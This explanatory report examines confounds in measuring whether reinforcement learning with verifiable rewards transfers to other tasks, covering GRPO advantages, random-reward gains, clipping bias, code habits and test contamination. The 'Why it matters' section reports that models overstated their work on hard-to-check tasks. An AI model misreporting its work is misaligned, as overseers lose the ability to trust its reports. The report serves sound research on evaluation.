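# Confounds in measuring transfer from verifiable-reward training

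## What does it mean for training on checkable answers to transfer?

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A central part of its later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For some tasks, a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematics solution with a known answer or by running code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which such a program, called the verifier, scores each answer as right or wrong.

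The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models. *Tulu 3* gave the model a fixed reward when the verifier accepted an answer and nothing otherwise, on about 30,000 prompts of three kinds: school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with a constraint that a program can test. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model, the reward model, on people's preferences between responses, then uses it to score the first model's responses. RLHF works on any request, including one for advice or a poem, while RLVR works only on requests where a verifier can check the response.

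Developers run RLVR on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and hope the model also improves at tasks that can't be checked this way. It is hard to tell whether this happens, because test scores can rise after RLVR for reasons that have little to do with what the verifier rewarded.

### One question and eight answers

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24, because 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 and there are 4 × 3 × 2 ways to choose the exponents of a divisor. The model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, with probabilities determined by its parameters, so eight attempts at the question differ. If two attempts end in 24 and the other six end in numbers such as 12, 18 and 20, the verifier extracts the last number from each, compares it with the answer key and outputs the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

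An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), then turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean of the eight rewards is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean times one minus the mean, here √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of the tokens in the two correct attempts and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the other six, in proportion to these numbers. The rarer a success, the more it counts:

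| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

Much of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that with one success in eight, the division magnifies the advantage about threefold. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division partly for that reason. In the top and bottom rows, every attempt has the same reward, so the advantages are zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The DAPO variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. GRPO also uses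 clipping, which limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. At the common setting of 0.2, raising the probability of a token that started at 10% brings no further gain above 12%.

The verifier checks only the final number, but every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the correct attempts happened to factorise first, run long, and put the answer in a box on the last line, the update reinforces all three habits. Some of these habits are specific to mathematics, while others would help on almost any test.

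GRPO also does not determine whether an answer is correct; it only receives the checker's verdicts, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. In *DeepSeekMath* those verdicts came from a learned reward model, and the arithmetic was the same, as it would be if a coin toss set the rewards. When a verifier errs, the error goes straight into the update. If one of the six rejected attempts had ended in the words "twenty-four", a better verifier would have accepted it, giving the group three successes and that attempt an advantage of +1.29. Instead it gets −0.58, and training discourages a correct solution. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measures how often the sign flips in this way by recomputing the advantages under different verifiers.

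### Where the training happens and where the test happens

The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study, and it may already have had other training. In *Breaking Barriers*, for example, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started their own training runs from a small base model that had already learned from a larger model's written-out reasoning. The source domain is the kind of task trained on, and the target domain is the kind of task on which researchers look for an improvement.

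The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right with a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On the divisor question, two correct attempts out of eight give an estimated pass@1 of 25%, a pass@4 of 79% (one minus the 15/70 chance that four attempts picked at random from the eight are all wrong) and a pass@8 of 100%. If training raises the count from two correct attempts to six, pass@1 triples to 75% and pass@8 stays at 100%. Training has made the model far more reliable on a question it could already solve within eight attempts.

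Training on checkable answers can transfer to tasks that differ from the training problems to varying degrees. The most similar tasks are new problems of the same kind. Tasks in another domain with checkable answers are less similar, as when a model trains on mathematics and takes a test in programming. Open-ended tasks differ most because they have no reference answer, so a person or another language model (an LLM judge) must assess the result. The second group includes some tests in fields such as law and medicine. Hu and colleagues contrast the "structured" reasoning of mathematics and code with the "unstructured" reasoning of law, medicine and finance, but their legal and medical tests still have answer keys. A multiple-choice question about a diagnosis is checkable even if the reasoning behind the answer is unstructured.

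One experiment measured transfer at all three distances in a single model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems with a rule-based verifier. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of similar problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. On HumanEval, where the model writes short programs, it rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares open-ended replies with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9%.

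The three scales are not comparable, and the base model had more room to improve on the other two tests, so it means little that training on mathematics improved the mathematics score least. The same team also trained the same base model on chat prompts, using a reward model and no reference answers, and it reached 82.3% on HumanEval. The 24-point gain in the programming score therefore did not require a mathematics verifier.

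### Transfer as a causal question

That result is why transfer needs a causal definition. Transfer from RLVR is the target score after training minus the score the same model would have had without what the reward signal taught. Nobody can observe the second score directly, since a model either had the training or did not. Researchers have to substitute another score, and their choice determines what the subtraction measures.

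Most studies measure transfer by comparing the trained model with its base model. Hu and colleagues subtract accuracy before training from accuracy after, averaged over the tests in a domain. They first applied this to 18 published models, but noted that the models differed in algorithm, settings and mixture of training data, so the comparison could not isolate any one cause. They then trained one base model in three separate runs under identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain. This is an improvement because the runs differ only in their training data. However, comparing each run with the base model still measures the effect of the whole run, including any changes that a run of that length and format would have produced under almost any reward.

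Suppose a model scores 40 on a programming test before training on mathematics and 55 afterwards. An otherwise identical run, whose rewards carry no information about correctness, ends at 50. The score rose by 15 points, but the verifier's information accounts for 5 of them, so the total rise doesn't measure how much of what the reward signal taught transfers to programming. The comparison with the second run can also mislead. If uninformative rewards had damaged the model and left it at 35, subtracting its score would give the verifier's contribution as 20 points, more than the whole rise.

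### What else can raise the score

Elicitation is the hardest alternative to pin down. It means getting a model to use an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one. Every base model has a prior, the set of behaviours it already tends to produce, and training can make some of these more frequent without adding new ones. In the simplest case, the model already solves a problem but fails to state the answer where the verifier looks for it, and training fixes the format. Yin and colleagues found little of this on MATH500, where correctly reasoned but badly formatted answers fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. But elicitation can also affect reasoning. A model may reason well on one attempt in four, and training may raise that to three in four. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning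 with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the central dispute in the field as whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning ability or mainly sharpens its selection among things it could already do. Pass@k offers some evidence. If the base model catches up once it has enough attempts, sharpening is the more likely explanation. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, it did not catch up on 90 competition problems within 32 attempts, which is not a large number.

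A model's training data may also contain the test questions or close variants of them, which is called contamination. A higher score may then reflect better recall of those items without any improvement in reasoning.

Then there is unequal measurement. A researcher may allow the trained model many attempts and the base model one, or give the base model a prompt that suits it badly. Tu and colleagues describe a less obvious version, in which the trained model simply answers more often. In a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 without a usable answer, and a related model after reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%. A benchmark that counts a blank as wrong would reward the second model for its guesses. (A third model, which had only imitated written-out reasoning, left 76 blank, so reinforcement learning is not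 the only way to get this effect.)

On open-ended tasks, scores also depend on the grader's preferences. If an LLM judge gives higher scores to long, neatly formatted replies, a model that has learned to write them will win more comparisons whether or not the content is better. Judges are also unstable. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that small changes, such as reordering the options or moving the instructions, can shift results by as much as the gains papers report.

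Elicitation, recall, unequal measurement and grader preference are rival explanations of the same gain in a transfer experiment, but they overlap, so the gain can't be divided into a separate share for each. Suppose a model saw a test question during its first training but retrieves the answer only when it writes out a long solution, and RLVR makes its solutions longer. That gain is both recall and elicitation, and subtracting a share for each would count it twice. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's developments, attempts a similar division for AI progress in general. It describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real capability, hidden contamination, optimisation for benchmarks and narrow reinforcement learning, and suggests 25% each, with low confidence. A transfer experiment can instead rule explanations out, or bound them, one comparison at a time.

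A flat score can also be misleading. The largest model with RLVR results in the main *Tulu 3* comparison scored 93.5% on a school mathematics test both before and after RLVR. Its developers attributed this to the score already being close to the test's ceiling, which left the model little room to show an improvement.

### Why it matters

If the gains stay in checkable domains, each further round of RLVR makes models better at what a program can mark but does little for their judgement. This would hurt safety research more than most fields. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear. Capabilities research is mostly about things that are easy to measure: train a model, run the benchmark, adjust, repeat. Alignment research, which aims to make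 AI systems reliably do what people intend, cannot work this way, because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to judge what indirect evidence implies, a fuzzy task on which human judgement is often systematically wrong. Models that were strong on crisp tasks but weak on fuzzy ones could produce safety assessments that look convincing but are mistaken. Redwood Research's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports signs of such a gap in daily use. Its author found that the models of the time oversold their work mostly on tasks that are hard to check, and blamed the way training grades those tasks, though he thought the extra harm to safety work was still modest.

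Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects transfer to be broad. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that developers already see "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He reasons by analogy with the first stage of training. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalised poorly. Models began to generalise once their training text covered much of the internet, and he expects the same as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He had some doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, finds him mostly right but adds that models do less well outside the kinds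 of task they trained on.

Bowkis and colleagues respond directly to Amodei with a rival explanation. They grant that models write well and that no program can check good writing. But people can recognise it, and developers train models on people's feedback about it, so the skill may come mostly from that feedback rather than from training on mathematics or code. On tasks that people judge poorly, such feedback would not help, and nobody could measure the transfer directly, because that requires a way to tell good work from bad.

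## How can random rewards raise a model's test score?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did the comparison run with uninformative rewards by replacing the verifier with a coin toss. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Training on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct rewards.

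The team posted the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and published it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both versions include these two figures. The more detailed measurements come from the first version.

### Five rules for handing out rewards

Every run used GRPO, with 16 answers to each training question. What differed was the rule that decided whether an answer earned 1 or 0. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and after 300 training steps the gains were as follows:

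| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority-vote answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

A spurious reward is one with little, no or negative correlation with correctness. The incorrect reward looks like the most perverse of these, since a right answer earns nothing. Shao and colleagues offer two reasons why it could still help. Many of the wrong answers lie close to the right one, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. And a model can only match a wrong answer if it finishes its solution and states a result in readable form, which makes this partly a format reward. (This run also used only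 the training questions on which the majority vote was wrong, so its data differed from the others'.)

Neither reason applies to the random reward, which is decided by a coin toss regardless of the answer. The random run improved more slowly than the others, most of which made large gains within 50 steps. At step 150 it scored 65.0% and the format run scored 71.4%. By step 300 the random run was ahead, at about 71% to the format run's 63%, so the ranking of the weaker rewards depends on when training stops.

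The chance of a reward made surprisingly little difference, as long as it was above zero. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance was 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1%, but did not change when it was zero. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains any reward, and the advantages in every other group are zero. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a lone rewarded answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, and the model gets a few large pushes instead of many small ones.

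The gains shrank on new questions. AIME is an annual American mathematics competition, and none of the models can have seen its 2025 questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each test has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question. Shao and colleagues suspect that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen learned before RLVR, though *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) point to memorised test material instead.

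The gains also shrank when the team repeated the experiment on eight more models, including Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. The OLMo2 models' scores stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. Incorrect and format rewards helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random rewards did not do so reliably.

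### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, which turns a reward of 0 into a negative advantage. When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised answers are correct too. A high share of correct answers among those rewarded therefore does not explain why random rewards work.

Suppose a coin toss decides the reward for each of the eight attempts at the divisor question, two of which are correct. If four tosses come up heads, those four attempts get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. A correct attempt is equally likely to get either advantage.

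The general proof is short. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, because each measures a distance from the group's own mean. The coin treats all the answers alike, so all G answers in a group have the same expected advantage. Therefore

G × E[advantage] = 0, and so E[advantage] = 0.

Without clipping, the expected update is this expected advantage multiplied by a quantity that does not depend on the coin, so it is also zero. A single update still moves the model, because any one set of tosses favours some answers over others, but the updates have no preferred direction.

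A result about faulty verifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the training signal as scaled by a factor J, which equals 1 minus the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts minus the share of right answers it rejects. A verifier that accepts answers at random with probability γ accepts wrong answers at rate γ and rejects right ones at rate 1 − γ, so J is zero for every γ. The theory they review predicts that the model drifts without direction when J = 0, and the code-generation experiments by Rad that they list found no learning in that case.

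### How clipping breaks the symmetry

A 21-point gain is large for undirected drift. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which this report has so far described only as a limit on how much one update can gain.

GRPO generates a batch of answers and then updates the model several times on that batch, eight times in these experiments, before generating new ones. For each token, let R be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For a token in an answer with advantage A, and with the clip range at 0.2, GRPO maximises

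min( R × A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where the clip function replaces any R below 0.8 with 0.8 and any R above 1.2 with 1.2. At the first update R is 1 and clipping does nothing. After that, R moves.

If A is positive, raising the token's probability increases the expression until R reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the expression is constant, so its gradient is zero and the upward push disappears. If A is negative, lowering the probability increases the expression until R reaches 0.8, where the downward push disappears for the same reason. Clipping therefore removes only pushes that would move the probability further from its starting value, and pushes back towards that value keep their full strength.

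With random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average. Call that average strength μ: the chance of a positive advantage times its mean size. (In the example with four heads in eight tosses, μ is one half.) Clipping then leaves the following:

| Current probability relative to the old one | Upward push | Downward push | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | μ | none | up, μ |
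| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | μ | μ | zero |
| Above 1.2 | none | μ | down, μ |

So with clipping, the expected update can be nonzero even though the expected advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues call this effect the clipping bias. It discourages the model from moving a probability outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value.

The table's symmetry does not hold for high-probability tokens, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the paper's example, a token starts at 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach. GRPO therefore never cuts an upward push on this token, but it does cut downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.68. On average, the bias can only raise the token's probability. The same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

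A rare token has no such protection. If its probability starts at 0.02, its limits are 0.016 and 0.024. A rise of less than half a percentage point takes it over the upper limit, where updates can only push it down. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, this asymmetry moves probability from what the model rarely does to what it usually does.

The last step is a conjecture, as they say themselves. A rare token whose probability drops below 0.016 is also pushed back up, and the updates change parameters that all tokens share, so we can't infer how a whole model behaves from two tokens considered separately. Their measurements fit the conjecture, because the average probability of the model's tokens rose during random-reward training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also find that clipping makes outputs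 more predictable under spurious rewards, but they dispute that greater predictability is enough to raise scores.

### Code that never runs

A model that does more of what it usually does will score higher only if its habits tend to produce correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a habit of writing Python code and predicting its output, which Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, and this tends to work. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it writes a short Python program that applies the distance formula, then writes "output: 10.816653826391969", then simplifies the answer to 3√13. The model cannot run Python, so it generated the decimal as text, and the decimal is correct.

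Before RLVR, 65% of the model's answers on MATH-500 contained code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share to over 90%, and in the run with random rewards it eventually reached 95.6%. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

If training had changed only the share of answers with code, while accuracy stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without, the overall score would have risen from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That 10-point rise is roughly half the gain from random rewards. The rest must come from other changes, or from questions on which switching to code helps more than the averages suggest. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Averaged over the different rewards, questions that the model first answered in words and later answered with code made up 58% of the total gain, although the model had originally answered only 35%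 of the test in words.

A more direct test needs no training. Shao and colleagues forced each model to begin its answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." The table sets the results beside each model's habits before training:

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall score | Score with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
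| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, more than two thirds of the gain from random rewards. However, its starting score is sensitive to prompts in general, and even nonsense text can raise it. The same bias does not help the other model families. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never writes code on these questions, so it has no coding habit to amplify. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2 also trained on example responses, almost always writes code, but does so badly. Its 40% accuracy without code is based on about ten answers, so the size of the gap between its accuracy with and without code is uncertain.

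The forced opening is also an imperfect test. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92% of its answers, and the answers with code were right 39.9% of the time, but the forced opening cut its score to 22.2%. The opening must have changed more than how often the model wrote code.

Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers, and its score rose at least as much as it had with the forced opening. Other models improved little. But Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Rewarding a habit helps when the habit already tends to accompany correct answers, but the reward does not ensure that it does.

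Code reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing "python", format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the researchers had predicted. But incorrect rewards helped as much as before on MATH-500, and somewhat less on harder tests. The model's tendency to repeat itself may account for some of the remaining gain. A reward for avoiding any string repeated more than ten times also raised its score, again with little benefit to other model families.

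Correct rewards also increased code use at first, but the share of answers with code then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. At step 150, 237 of its 500 answers contained code, compared with 325 before training and 466 under format rewards. It scored 78.2%, compared with 71.4% in the format run. Correct rewards still helped when answers with code earned nothing. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something from them beyond using an old habit more often.

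Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, improved by using less code. It did worse with code than with reasoning in words, and 94% of its gain came from questions on which training led it to stop using code. Even incorrect rewards produced this switch. Because two models from the same developer gained from spurious rewards by changing in opposite ways, it is hard to predict what a weak reward will do to a model nobody has examined.

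### Training without the clip

If clipping turns noise into a gain, removing it should make the gain disappear. Shao and colleagues removed its effect in three separate ways: deleting the clip from the formula, enlarging the mini-batch so that each batch of answers was used for only one update, and generating fewer answers at a time, which also left one update per batch. With only one update per batch, R is always 1, so there is nothing to clip. In their main comparison, random rewards with clipping increased both code use and accuracy, while none of the runs without clipping increased both within 650 steps.

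Repeating the runs with different random seeds gave less clear results. Runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it showed no meaningful improvement on average. But when the researchers deleted the clip, results varied widely between runs, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. The single-update runs were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. Deleting the clip is the only version that changes nothing else, but it is also the noisiest, so the evidence for clipping's effect comes from an average over a small number of highly variable runs.

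Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO's role by replacing it with RLoo and REBEL, neither of which uses clipping. RLoo compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with these methods, its performance stayed flat on random rewards and rose only with correct rewards. With GRPO, random rewards changed performance considerably, raising it with one random seed and lowering it with another.

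They then tested the algorithms without language, on a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start, while a plain policy-gradient method did not. This supports the claim that GRPO reinforces choices a model already tends to make. It doesn't show that clipping is the cause, because the algorithms differ in other ways, including whether they divide by the standard deviation. The run that got worse is also hard to reconcile with the consistent gains that Shao and colleagues report.

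### What this does to a transfer study

Much of the open research on RLVR has used Qwen models, because their weights are public and they do well at mathematics. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods on a wider range of models. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen but, with few exceptions, not on other model families. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new reward on several families and against spurious rewards, which the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* describes as diagnostic controls.

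A transfer gain on such a model therefore does not show that the reward taught it anything. Suppose a team trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with a perfect verifier, and its score on a programming test rises. The training may have taught the model to break problems into steps, which would be real transfer. Or it may only have made the model write Python more often, as random rewards would have done. Comparing the scores before and after training cannot distinguish these two explanations.

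That example goes beyond the evidence. Shao and colleagues tested their models only on mathematics, so their results do not show whether random rewards raise scores in another domain. Their June 2025 experiments also included no Qwen3 model, so they cannot show how much of the programming gain that Yin and colleagues observed would have occurred with random rewards.

Correct rewards do teach something. On OLMo2 they were the only rewards that produced a substantial gain, and on AIME 2025 they kept a clear lead. But the 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards on MATH-500 doesn't measure what the verifier taught. By step 150 the correct-reward run was solving most problems in words and the random-reward run was solving most in code, so the gain from correct rewards is not simply the gain from random rewards plus the verifier's contribution.

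Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, argued in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 essay for the newsletter Interconnects, that academic experiments use far less computing power than training runs at the leading laboratories. He accepted that small runs mostly bring out what a model can already do, but expected much larger ones to teach it new behaviour. Each run by Shao and colleagues took about a day on eight graphics processors, so they did not test that prediction.

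## How much of the gain is memory of the test?

Shao and colleagues attributed much of the random-reward gain to habits such as writing code. The model may also have already seen the answers. The MATH-500 questions have been online for years, often next to worked solutions, and Alibaba trained its Qwen models on text from across the web. RLVR could then raise the score by making the model better at recalling those solutions.

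In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested for memorization by showing models only the beginning of each question. They posted the paper in July 2025, and the AAAI conference version followed in March 2026.

### Finishing the question

In a partial-prompt probe, the researchers cut a question off after 80%, 60% or 40% of its text and let the model continue, always taking the most probable next token. They count how often the continuation matches the missing text exactly and how often it goes on to reach the correct answer. A model that has never seen a question can sometimes guess a short ending, but it will rarely reproduce the last 40% word for word.

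One MATH-500 question is how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly as it appears in the test, including 2²⁴, then worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question, about divisors, and answered that one.

The table shows how often three models completed a question exactly from 60% of its text:

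| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME rows are the most convincing, because the competition uses the same format every year. Qwen3-14B-Base completed ten of the 30 questions from 2024 and none from 2025. A general ability to guess how competition questions end would have helped in both years.

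The answer counts are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of their text, and 72.2% when given all of it. Llama3.1-8B scored 2.4% on the truncated questions, but only 1.6% on the full ones in the same set-up, so its low score isn't evidence about memory. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairer comparison, correctly answered 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones. Either Llama was also trained on some of the test, or a fair number of these questions can be guessed without their endings.

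Tu and colleagues ran the same probe on more models and found that the effect grows with model size. Given 80% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-0.6B-Base answered 26.4% correctly, the 4B model 43.2% and the 14B model 58.2%. On AIME 2025, the 14B model answered none correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wu and colleagues found that the model solved only one of the 30 questions even with the full text. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is a more useful control. Given 80% of the text, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 19.4% of the questions exactly and a Llama model completed 19.9%, so Qwen has no general advantage at finishing truncated questions.

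### Arithmetic that nobody has seen

The probe shows that Qwen models remember many of the questions, but not that this memory caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues needed questions that no model could have memorised, so they wrote a program to generate them.

The program, RandomCalculation, starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It builds longer expressions by picking two shorter ones at random and adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them. The full set has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps.

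The answers are often long decimals. One five-step example comes to 8586.00036544592. A verifier that demanded an exact match would almost never give a reward, so the researchers used a graded one. For a model's answer a and the true answer b,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998. An answer of 8500 is only 1% off, but it loses the whole first half of the reward and earns about 0.495.

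The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of one length, either five or ten steps, and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the starting model's best reward in 16 attempts per problem. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones, and the researchers attributed them to the model learning the answer format. Inverted rewards, which are highest for the worst answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

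Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the reason random rewards help on MATH-500, and that their results rule out Qwen's mathematical strength as the explanation. The claim to have ruled out mathematical strength is too strong, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than leakage. Its problems are bare expressions, so the model doesn't have to understand a description, choose a method or set up an equation, which are steps where a habit such as writing code could help. If Qwen has no underused habit that improves long arithmetic, random rewards would do nothing on RandomCalculation even if MATH-500 had never leaked. The reward and the evaluation metric also differ, since both score how close an answer is instead of whether it is right.

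A better control would use new questions of the same kind as the old ones. Shao and colleagues come close to this with their AIME results, where random rewards helped more on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones. Contamination explains this difference better than a general coding habit, which should help in both years. But the tests are too small for this comparison to be strong evidence on its own.

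Memory and clipping are also compatible explanations. As the previous section described, clipping tends to raise the probability of tokens that are already likely. Wu and colleagues looked at the digits of the final answers and found that, on MATH-500, the model gave them consistently high probabilities before RLVR began. On ten-step arithmetic the probabilities were more spread out, with 0.5 a typical value. A token at 0.5 has clip limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates rarely take it past either, so clipping rarely acts on it. On this account, clipping supplies the push and memory supplies a correct answer to push towards. However, a model would also give high probabilities to digits it had just worked out correctly, so high probability is not itself a sign of memory. (Some of the MATH-500 gain has a duller cause, a chat template that lowered the starting score.)

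### Looking inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (posted in January 2026 and published at ICML), Lecheng Yan and colleagues studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on spurious rewards. They compared its behaviour on MATH-500 with that on LiveMathBench, which they treated as uncontaminated.

Accuracy rose sharply on MATH-500 and slightly on LiveMathBench, a clean test. After training, the model was much better at completing the missing text of the MATH-500 questions that went from wrong to right. On LiveMathBench, completion did not improve, and much the same questions went from wrong to right whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to better formatting and to training eliciting abilities the model already had.

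They also tracked perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while the perplexity of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo2. The researchers interpret the divergence as a sign that the model was learning a shortcut from question to stored answer at the expense of its general grasp of language. Answer perplexity would also fall if a model had learned to solve the problems, though it is hard to see how incorrect rewards would teach that.

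To locate the shortcut, they copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked how much of the trained model's accuracy the base model gained. This pointed to layers 18 to 20 of the model's 28. They then restored part of those layers to its state before RLVR. Accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. On the corresponding questions from the other benchmarks, it fell from 88% to 72% for MinervaMath and stayed at 70% for LiveMathBench.

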